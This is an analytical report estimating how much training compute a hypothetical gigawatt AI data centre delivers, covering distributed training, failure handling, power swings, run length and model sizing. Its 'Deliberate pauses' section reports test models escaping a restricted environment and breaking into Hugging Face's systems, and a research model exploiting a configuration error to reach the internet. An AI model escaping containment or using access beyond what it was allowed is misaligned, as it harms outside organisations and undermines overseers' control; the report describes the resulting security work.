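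Mehboob and colleagues focus on the energy that sites waste while they wait or transmit. Their method, PowerScale, groups sites that are near each other and have similar amounts of spare power. Sites within a group synchronise often, and each group sends a combined update to a global model without waiting for the others. As the model converges, the groups send updates less often. In a simulation of 100 sites training an image classifier, PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than a system in which every site reports to one central point each round. Compared with the fastest existing method, it took about as long to train and used 2.4 times less energy.

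These savings probably don't apply to large language models trained over dedicated fibre. The energy used for computation hardly changes, so waiting and transmission must have used about three quarters of the energy in the simulated baseline. In Epoch's design, the exchange takes less than 5% of the time, which leaves little to save. On a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare, the reduction was only 1.65-fold. The simulation also fixes each site's power at a share of its maximum, so it is unclear how well it tests PowerScale's response to power that changes during a run.

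### From small models to the frontier

Success with small models is weaker evidence for large DiLoCo runs than for large synchronous runs across sites. A synchronous run computes essentially the same gradients whether its chips are in one building or two, so distance can make it slower or less reliable but doesn't change what the model learns. A developer would see most of the slowdown within days and could go back to one site.

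DiLoCo changes the training itself, and a loss of quality might appear only after months, so short trials could mislead a developer, as they can with 4-bit arithmetic. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens took 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the imaginary site's run would be about 130,000 times larger. Google DeepMind (2026) has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of just 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B is larger, with 72 billion parameters, and was trained over the internet with a variant of DiLoCo. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, still thousands of times less than the imaginary site's run.

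Douillard and colleagues find that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, so its small-scale results may understate how well it would work in a large run. But extending that trend to the frontier means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Google DeepMind calls the method practical for production-level pretraining, but *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described it as research in July.

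For a company that owns petabit links between a few large sites, ordinary synchronous training is the safer choice. DiLoCo could recover at most the 5% or so of time lost to the exchange, and even a small loss of quality could cancel out that gain. DiLoCo helps more when hardware fails often, since a fault in one group of chips doesn't stop the others. In Douillard and colleagues' simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, DiLoCo with eight groups kept goodput at 88%, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without broken chips.

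## Keeping a run going through failures and power swings

One broken chip can stop a synchronous run, because the other chips can't finish the step without its results. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) examines 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and describes how a single failed component can leave thousands of GPUs idle. The risk rises quickly with the size of the job. If one server in a thousand is faulty, a job on 1,000 servers has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty server.

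These stoppages lower a run's goodput. Kokolis and colleagues divide a running job's lost time into time spent repeating work after a failure, restarting, and saving its state in case of the next failure.

### How often large runs fail

Meta's log for Llama 3.1 405B, trained in 2024, is a useful baseline. Tom's Hardware's summary of it, *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, 47 of them planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours, or once per 51,000 chip-hours. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them, and the rest came from software bugs, network cables, network adapters and other faults. Only two CPUs failed. Automatic systems handled all but three interruptions without much human help, and training was under way about 90% of the time. An average interruption therefore stopped training for roughly 17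 minutes.

Meta's newest figures come from Prometheus. Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% for the pretraining of Muse Wonder and more than 90% for its reinforcement learning, with about one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the interval between interruptions to more than 54,000 chip-hours. The interruption rate per chip is about the same as for Llama 3, but each GB200 trains 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so Meta now completes more than twice as much training between interruptions.

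Broken chips cause only some of these interruptions. Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that a 0.01% failure rate guarantees daily failures for anyone with more than 10,000 GPUs. If that rate is per day, it equals one failure per 240,000 chip-hours, a fifth of the rate at which Meta's runs stopped.

A press figure for Prometheus conflicts with Meta's own figure of one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours in real training runs. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which relays a report in The Register, Meta cut daily interruptions per 8,000 chips from about 1,000 to about 11 within a year. Eleven a day is one per 17,500 chip-hours, while Meta's figure would mean only four a day. The units don't explain the difference, because Meta's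 target of two a day equals 96,000 chip-hours, close to its other stated target of 100,000. The 11 may date from before the Muse Wonder runs, or it may include events that didn't stop a whole run. Meta's 47,000 is the better basis for a plan, but the discrepancy is unresolved.

The starting rate of 1,000 interruptions a day equals one per 192 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on the imaginary site's 460,000 chips would be interrupted every 1.5 seconds, and a 4.5-second training step would hardly ever finish. So a new site probably can't begin a full-size run as soon as its last chip arrives, and each month of repairs costs about $510 million in idle capital.

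### Saving the run's state

Software limits the damage by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and of the averages that Adam keeps. After a failure, the chips return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Frequent checkpoints take up time themselves, and infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. If a checkpoint takes C seconds, the software saves one every τ seconds, and failures come M seconds apart on average, then

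share of time lost ≈ C/τ + τ/(2M)

The 2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

**τ = √(2 × C × M)**, with a loss of √(2C/M)

The table applies it to checkpoints of 5 seconds and Meta's 47,000 chip-hours, and supposes that every interruption stops the whole run.

| Chips in the run | Time between interruptions | Best time between checkpoints | Time lost, before restarts |
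|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 5.4 minutes | 3% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 8% |
| 460,000 | 6.1 minutes | 61 seconds | 16% |
| 550,000 | 5.1 minutes | 55 seconds | 18% |

Five seconds is fast for a checkpoint of this size. At 12 bytes per parameter, the dense model with 5.8 trillion parameters has a 70-terabyte checkpoint. All copies of the model are identical, so the chips can share the writing, and each sends only about 150 MB. But the storage system has to take in 14 terabytes per second. Meta spreads its checkpoints over several tiers of storage, according to ServerNews. With such a system, training can resume once the fastest tier has the data, and the slower tiers can copy it later.

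Restarts are the larger problem. If each one takes a minute, the imaginary site loses another 16% of its time. If the run loses 17 minutes to each interruption, as Llama 3's did, the next failure will usually come before the chips have recovered from the last one, and the run will make almost no progress. Better checkpoints can't fix this, so a run on hundreds of thousands of chips has to continue while some of its hardware is broken.

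### Spare chips and isolated copies

Meta uses 64 of the 72 chips in each NVLink domain and keeps the other eight as spares. The spares have to be in the same domain because a chip elsewhere would lack the fast links that tensor parallelism needs. A chip failure still interrupts training, but a spare can take over without waiting for a repair.

Eight spares per domain seems reasonable. Meta's servers hold two GB200s each, so eight spares cover the removal of four servers for repair. At one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours, a domain with 64 working chips should have about three interruptions in 100 days, some of them unrelated to its hardware, so most domains could get through the run without a repair. Using 64 chips is also convenient because the dimensions of a model's matrices usually divide evenly by 64 but often not by 72.

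The larger saving comes from isolating the failure. With data parallelism, when one copy of the model fails, the others can continue. ServerNews reports that Meta confines a fault to one copy while the others repeat the step and continue. According to Hardwareluxx, Meta can also restart the affected copy on other hardware.

The design in the earlier section on splitting a run puts 400 copies of the model at the imaginary site. If each failure makes every copy repeat a full 4.5-second step, and failures come 6.1 minutes apart, the run loses 1.2% of its time. If the broken copy then takes ten minutes to return, one or two copies will be missing at any moment, which loses another 0.4%. The total loss is under 2%, compared with 16% plus restarts for a run that stops completely. Losing one copy also shrinks the batch by 0.25%, too little to affect training.

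Isolation also works for some larger faults. Ardestani and colleagues describe Meta's 150 MW site as five buildings with four data halls each, wired so that an electrical fault should affect only one hall. Each hall holds about 4,000 chips. If the developer places each copy within as few halls as possible, losing a hall stops perhaps four or five copies.

These calculations assume that the software notices a failure immediately, which is difficult. In PyTorch, a common training framework, a chip reports a timeout if an exchange of data hasn't finished within several minutes, which is about the average time between failures on the imaginary site. The chip that reports the timeout also isn't always the one that failed. Kokolis and colleagues describe a healthy chip that times out because another one got stuck loading data and never joined the exchange.

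Meta's older clusters ran health checks on every server every five minutes. If a check found a serious fault, such as a broken NVLink connection or a memory error that the hardware couldn't correct, the scheduler removed the server at once and restarted its jobs elsewhere. For minor faults, it waited until the job ended to remove the server. Without these checks, the scheduler could keep restarting a job on the same bad server. Meta tuned the checks to avoid false alarms, and fewer than 1% of successful jobs had a failed check.

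The 72-chip domain has made checking harder. Each domain contains 5,184 NVLink signal connections, so the imaginary site has about 33 million, and a slightly weak signal can make a link repeatedly drop out and reconnect. Meta stress-tests the connections before putting a system into service and monitors them continuously afterwards.

Good isolation also weakens the case for DiLoCo at a single site. DiLoCo kept goodput much higher than ordinary training in a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, but that simulation had about 137 failures an hour. At Meta's failure rate, the imaginary site would have about ten an hour.

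### Slow chips and wrong answers

One slow chip delays all the others without triggering an alarm. If one chip out of 460,000 works at 90% of normal speed, the arithmetic in every step takes about 11% longer, which slows the arithmetic as much as losing 46,000 chips. The usual sign is a drop in tokens per second. Engineers can find the slow chip by comparing waiting times, because it reaches each exchange last and waits the least. Meta built tools for this during the Llama 3 run. It also found that midday heat changed the speed of the whole run by 1% to 2%, because the chips adjusted their clocks to the temperature.

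Slow chips lower utilisation, but some companies count the same loss against goodput. Lee and colleagues, for instance, include slowdowns as well as stops among the causes of lower goodput. Anyone who combines figures from different companies has to check that the loss is counted only once.

Silent data corruption is worse, because a defective chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault. A very large wrong value may cause a sudden jump in the model's error or produce results that aren't valid numbers, while a small one may look like ordinary noise in the gradients. Isolating the affected copy of the model doesn't help once the software has averaged its gradient with the others, since every copy then makes the same bad update. The developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the fault, so keeping only the latest one is risky.

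A jump in the error can come from a defective chip or from the training method, as it did with SOAP at large batches. Engineers can test for a hardware fault by repeating the step with the same data on different chips. If the jump happens again, the cause is probably the data or the method. They can also compare the parameters of different copies of the model, which should match exactly after each update. This comparison finds a chip that miscalculated an update, but not one whose bad gradient went into the average.

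### Power swings

A chip draws less power while it waits for data than while it multiplies matrices. In a synchronous run, all the chips wait at about the same time in each step, so the whole site's power demand falls and then jumps back up.

If each of the 460,000 chips drew 500 W less during a data exchange, the imaginary site's demand would drop by 230 MW, nearly a quarter, every 4.5 seconds and recover a fraction of a second later. The swing is smaller if the chips exchange most of their data during the backward pass, and larger when a whole job starts or stops. ServerNews reports that at Prometheus, tens of thousands of chips switching on or off together can overload the electrical equipment.

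Meta had the same trouble with Llama 3, with power swings of up to tens of megawatts that strained the grid, Tom's Hardware reports. The run's 16,384 chips could draw at most 11 MW, or about 20 MW with the rest of the computing equipment, based on Epoch AI's ratios. Swings that large must have involved nearly the whole run starting or stopping, unless other jobs at the data centre contributed.

Grid operators have to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and a power plant can't change its output by 230 MW in a fraction of a second. A large grid can absorb one such jump, but regular repetition is more dangerous. Large grids have natural oscillations in which power flows back and forth between regions, typically once every one to ten seconds, and a load that rises and falls every 4.5 seconds could amplify them. A site with its own gas plant has no large grid to help absorb the swings,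 so its turbines and batteries have to handle them in full.

The cheapest remedy is to run dummy calculations. During a pause, the chips do arithmetic whose results the software throws away, which keeps their power draw steady. If the pause lasts 0.2 seconds in each step, this adds about 1% to the imaginary site's electricity use, or about $5 million a year. The bigger drawback is that training can slow down, because the dummy work can compete with the data exchange for memory and power. The software can also use dummy calculations when a job starts or ends, raising or lowering the load one copy at a time in steps of about 2.5 MW.

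Equipment can smooth the swings without making the chips do useless arithmetic. Covering a drop of 500 W for 0.2 seconds takes 100 joules per chip, which capacitors in the rack's power supplies can store. A sudden stop takes much more storage, because replacing or absorbing 230 MW for ten minutes takes 38 megawatt-hours, which requires large batteries like those at xAI's Colossus 2. Batteries cost more than software, but they still work when the software that controls the chips has crashed, so a large site probably needs both batteries and software.

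Isolation also limits power swings. If the whole run stopped at every failure, its power draw would drop by most of a gigawatt every six minutes, whereas losing one isolated copy lowers it by only about 2.5 MW.

### What the imaginary site delivers

With 85% goodput, the imaginary site's useful computing rate falls from 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to an average of 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which adds up to 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A site with a full gigawatt of IT power and 550,000 chips would average 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

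Those figures treat every chip as part of the run. Whether Meta's 85% already allows for the spares depends on how goodput is defined. Kokolis and colleagues define it as the productive work a whole cluster completes as a share of the most it could complete, so idle spares lower it. Lee and colleagues write about the goodput of a job, which suggests that they count only the chips working on it. If so, the spares reduce the imaginary site's average by another ninth, to 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The owner can recover a little by giving the spares' unused power to the working chips, but raising a GB200's power limit from 1,000 to 1,200 W makes it only about 5% faster.

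Whether a site this large could reach 85% goodput is also uncertain. With one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours, a run can lose only about 7,000 chip-hours per interruption and still reach 85%. That is equivalent to stopping the whole run for just over four minutes on 100,000 chips, but only 55 seconds on 460,000. Isolating failed copies of the model should keep losses within that limit for most faults, though not for a software bug that stops every copy at once. Reinforcement learning should tolerate interruptions better because chips generate many of the rollouts independently, which may be why Meta's goodput was higher there.

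For pretraining, 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days is a sensible planning figure. It allows for the spares and is about six times the estimate for Grok 4.

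## Deciding how long to train and how much of the fleet to use

At the planning rate of 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the imaginary site completes 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, more than the estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Each extra month adds 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4. A company could therefore get a much larger total by training for a year or two. The main argument against doing so is that chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish on the same day with a better model.

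### When a late start wins

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculate how long a run can usefully last. They consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Waiting a month gets the developer better chips but leaves a month less to use them. If computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years has to start with chips that are worse than those on sale at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gL), so

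computing done by the deadline ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The product is largest at L = 1/g. Beyond that length, starting earlier lowers the total, because using older chips reduces it by more than the extra time adds. In 2022, computing per dollar was growing by about a third a year, so g was 0.28 and the limit was 3.6 years.

A developer who waits can use better methods as well as better chips. Better methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. The developer may also have a larger budget, since companies have been spending more on each new run. These growth rates add up and shorten the limit on training time.

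| What improves during the wait | Combined rate g, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and methods, at Epoch AI's 2025 rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The two rows with budgets assume that the developer buys all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, it doesn't need to wait for more money. But the training method is harder to change partway through, so progress in methods still shortens the run. With the 2022 growth rates, the limit in that case is 10.2 months, a result Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026.

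Epoch AI took its original rate of improvement in methods from image recognition, and suspected it was too low. Its 2025 update assumes that methods improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold each year, and leaves out budgets. The limit on training time is then 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about methods, which may be improving anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year.

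Leading developers' training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, but possibly as late as September 2029. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a one-year limit, which runs would reach around 2029. It also estimated that training compute grew 4.8-fold a year but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted equally long. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep training compute growing at the same rate only by adding computing power faster.

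### Do developers plan this way?

Developers probably don't time their runs according to the 2022 calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentoring programme between Epoch and Harvard students, compares that calculation with 95 actual runs. The longest took six months, which is consistent with all but the strictest limits. But the average run used chips that were already 2.5 years out of date, so the developers can't have been timing their runs to get the newest hardware.

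The paper also questions two of the assumptions. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a three-month run usually doesn't get the developer a better chip. And a company keeps its chips when a run ends, so it can buy a large number shortly before the deadline without wasting them. If chips were rented by the hour, the best plan on this calculation would be to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number, but in practice a run can't be divided among unlimited chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, but OpenAI reportedly does so mostly on long contracts, which puts it in much the same position as an owner.

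These data are better evidence about ordinary research than about gigawatt sites. The paper tested whether larger runs fitted the theory better, but its threshold for a large run was 10²⁰ FLOP, which the imaginary site completes in under a second.

In a reply, an Epoch researcher writes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. He still expects a limit of about a year on training runs to hold as long as chips and methods keep improving at recent rates. This seems right, so the calculation is useful as an upper limit but doesn't predict how long a particular company will train.

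The limit is also a poor target for the owner of the imaginary site. Its chips are already installed, so only progress in methods matters, and if methods improve threefold a year, the formula gives a limit of 11 months. Suppose two companies own identical sites and each wants a finished model in 200 days. The first trains for all 200 days. The second uses its site for other work for 100 days, then trains for 100 days with methods that have become 1.35 times as efficient. The second company gets about two thirds of the first's effective compute from half the chip time. Which company made the better choice depends on how valuable the second company's other work was.

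### Months, weeks or days

The largest training runs with known or estimated lengths took months. GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

By contrast, Lockwood (2026) concludes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that developers now prefer to train for hours or days. He worked on large training clusters at Microsoft and is now at VAST, a data storage company, and he draws on data from "a couple dozen production training runs". A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000. With a short run, engineers don't have to watch the cluster around the clock for weeks. A short run also wastes less time if it fails, which matters because a large model can look stable early on and later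 become useless.

Lockwood's data are better evidence about the typical run than about the largest. His sample is small, and he describes both the models and the clusters as moderately sized. Developers make many small runs for every large one, so most runs in a sample of production runs would be short even if every leading company still trained its main model for months. Lockwood also says that his talk, given at a supercomputing conference, was partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly editorial.

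Larger runs are also harder to shorten, because adding chips requires larger batches. A medium-sized run may still be able to increase its batch size, but the imaginary site is already near the limit.

Some recent runs fall in between. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s with 90% goodput, and Lockwood quotes Microsoft as saying that 51 hours were lost. If that was a tenth of the total, the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. The imaginary site's chips could supply the same number of chip-hours in about nine hours.

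### The total for the imaginary site

A hundred days is therefore a reasonable length for a very large run, though not a typical length for training runs in general. It gives the imaginary site its planning figure of 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with a full gigawatt of IT power, at 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, would complete 4.1 × 10²⁷, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ after setting aside spare chips. **So a gigawatt delivers 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.**

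The table shows how the total for the imaginary site changes with the length of the run and the share of the chips it uses. All figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 85% goodput, and allow for spares.

| Length of run | A quarter of the site | Half of the site | The whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 days | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
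| 260 days, Epoch AI's limit | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

Every figure falls by a quarter at 30% utilisation and rises by a quarter at 50%. The full range is then 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 9.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from a third of Grok 4's estimated total to about twenty times that total.

The company's choices about how long to train and how many chips to use change the total training compute 35-fold, while raising utilisation from 30% to 50% changes it less than twofold. An outsider who knows a site's size but nothing about its schedule can't say much about how large a training run the company has done there.

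The 100 days also have to cover every stage of training that uses the site. If the last 30 go to reinforcement learning, pretraining gets 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What else needs the chips

OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows that the final training run can be a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures come from documents prepared for investors that September, so the last quarter is projected. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

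OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on the final training of models that it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating training data, and models that it never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

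These are shares of money, and the final run's share of the actual FLOP is probably higher, because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between tests leave chips idle more often during experiments. The ability to copy what the leaders have already found to work may not fully explain MiniMax's higher share, since Z.ai should have the same advantage and its share is close to OpenAI's.

Experiments take so much computing because mistakes in a large run are expensive. Using the whole imaginary site for 100 days costs $1.7 billion in capital charges alone, so a company will pay for many trials to avoid choosing a bad method. The site could instead use those 100 days for about 140 runs of GPT-4's size, some to test ideas and others to train smaller models that are cheaper to serve.

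Serving customers has been taking a growing share of AI developers' computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using most of it for research the year before. The table gives Epoch's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, with details from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

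| Developer | H100 equivalents (90% range) | How the computing is divided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) | half research and training, half serving |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5) | nearly half of Google's working AI chips; perhaps 1 million for research and training |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7) | most spending on research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6) | about half of Meta's working AI chips; much of the rest recommends posts and advertisements |
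| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million (0.55–0.7) | about half since rented to Anthropic |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company publishes how much capacity its AI laboratory gets. Epoch describes its estimate for Meta's division as rough. The figure for OpenAI is more reliable because it starts from the 1.9 GW of capacity that the company disclosed, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives almost the same result.

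By Epoch's conversion, a GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the imaginary site equals 1.2 million H100s. That is about as much as Anthropic had for all purposes at the end of 2025, and more than the roughly 900,000 that OpenAI used for research and training. Neither company could have used such a site for one run without stopping most of its other work. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets will each grow to 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which would make the imaginary site about a sixth of either fleet.

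Using a sixth of a fleet for one run would not be unusual. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 390,000 a year later. If growth was steady, it had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, and GPT-4.5 took between a fifth and a half of them. GPT-6 Astra probably took a smaller share, although Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest. It used about 100,000 GPUs. If these were GB200s, they needed about 0.18 GW of IT power, less than a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The next run may be closer in size to the imaginary site's, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online.

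Customer demand helps explain why one training run doesn't get more of the fleet. An OpenAI memo quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* calls compute "a product constraint". OpenAI had a reason to stress this, because the memo was arguing that its lead over Anthropic in computing capacity mattered, but rental prices support the claim. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in 2026. OpenAI's own researchers are also using more compute. Their use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

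A planner should therefore price a run at what the chips could earn elsewhere. In August 2025, a GB200 rented for about $3.30 an hour, according to a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI cites. At that price, renting 460,000 chips for 100 days would cost $3.6 billion, about twice the capital charge. No one could rent out a whole gigawatt at short notice without lowering the price, but a company that is turning customers away could use many of the chips to serve them.

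### How much more computing is there to take?

A developer that wants a larger run without cutting other work can try to get a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The September estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if chips take three months to go from sale to operation and 51% if they take six. "Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain.

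The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and other work. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking over some of this compute by growing faster than the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their fleets could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. To grow a training run faster than that, they would have to move chips away from serving customers and running experiments.

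### Deliberate pauses

A company can also stop a run on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer while it tightened isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted this run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

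Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, evaluations and work on customer products continued during the pause, so the chips weren't necessarily idle. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes, but gave no figure.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security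 concerns*.

If the imaginary site sat idle for 11 days, the capital charge would be about $185 million. If the release date couldn't move, a 100-day run would shrink to 89 days and 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the same loss as if goodput fell from 85% to 76%. The owner can avoid most of the financial loss by having other work ready, such as serving customers with older models, which is easier when the pause covers only one run. The September pause also stopped OpenAI's staff from using its most advanced models, so experiments that relied on those models as coding agents would have had to stop too.

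Pauses of this kind are probably more likely during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. A model in pretraining only predicts text, while one in reinforcement learning may run programs and use tools, and so could reach systems outside the test. If a company plans a long reinforcement learning stage at the end of a 100-day schedule, a pause during that stage leaves the least time to recover.

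## Choosing the size of the model

The owner of the imaginary site can use the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a huge model on relatively little text or a smaller one on much more. The two runs would take equally long and use the same power, but the models would differ in quality and in how much they cost to use.

### How accurate the factor of 6 is

The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, is an approximation.

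*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared this rule with a detailed count for mixture-of-experts models. The two agreed closely at every level of sparsity (the share of experts or parameters that a token doesn't use), and agreed better as models grew. But the test used texts of only 2,048 tokens. In a dense model whose layers pass on 16,384 numbers per token, comparing tokens with one another adds under 2% to the detailed count at that length, but doubles it at 131,072 tokens.

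### The Chinchilla split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 dense models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final error to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of too little training. If the compute C is fixed, then D = C/(6N), so the error depends only on N:

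error = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the second term and raises the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the error by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for the ratio of tokens to parameters gives

**D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))**

If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters does not depend on compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that they are close in practice, so the ratio hardly changes with the size of the run. Parameters and tokens then both grow roughly with the square root of compute.

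Developers had been following an older rule, under which they would use ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. If this rule were extended from GPT-3 to the imaginary site, the site would train a model with about 190 trillion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's team attribute much of the difference between the two rules to a flaw in the earlier experiments. Training software normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as a run proceeds. The earlier researchers had used the same schedule of adjustments for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they should have.

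Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new rule gave the same benefit as using 1.75 times the compute for models on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times for one on the scale of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

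### Is 20 tokens per parameter still right?

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule, although the formula published with it implied about 70. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, then refitted the formula. The new fit gave about 20, in line with the two other methods in the original paper. The original team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early.

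This correction matters more at larger scales. At 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the original coefficients give 128 tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones give 15.

The training data may also affect the ratio, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute, the Chinchilla paper recommends 40 billion parameters with one dataset and 73 billion with another. The 40 billion figure comes from the faulty fit, so much of the gap is probably not due to the data.

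A bigger problem is that the rule has to be extrapolated far beyond the runs it is based on. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the reconstructed runs had at most 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the imaginary site's model would have about 360 times as many of each. Besiroglu and colleagues give an 80% interval of roughly ±0.025 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Over six orders of magnitude of compute, an error of 0.025 changes the best size 1.4-fold and the ratio of tokens to parameters twofold. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

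| Basis for the ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Chinchilla formula | 15 | 6.7 trillion | 99 trillion |
| Common rule | 20 | 5.8 trillion | 115 trillion |
| Meta's ratio for Llama 3 | 40 | 4.1 trillion | 160 trillion |
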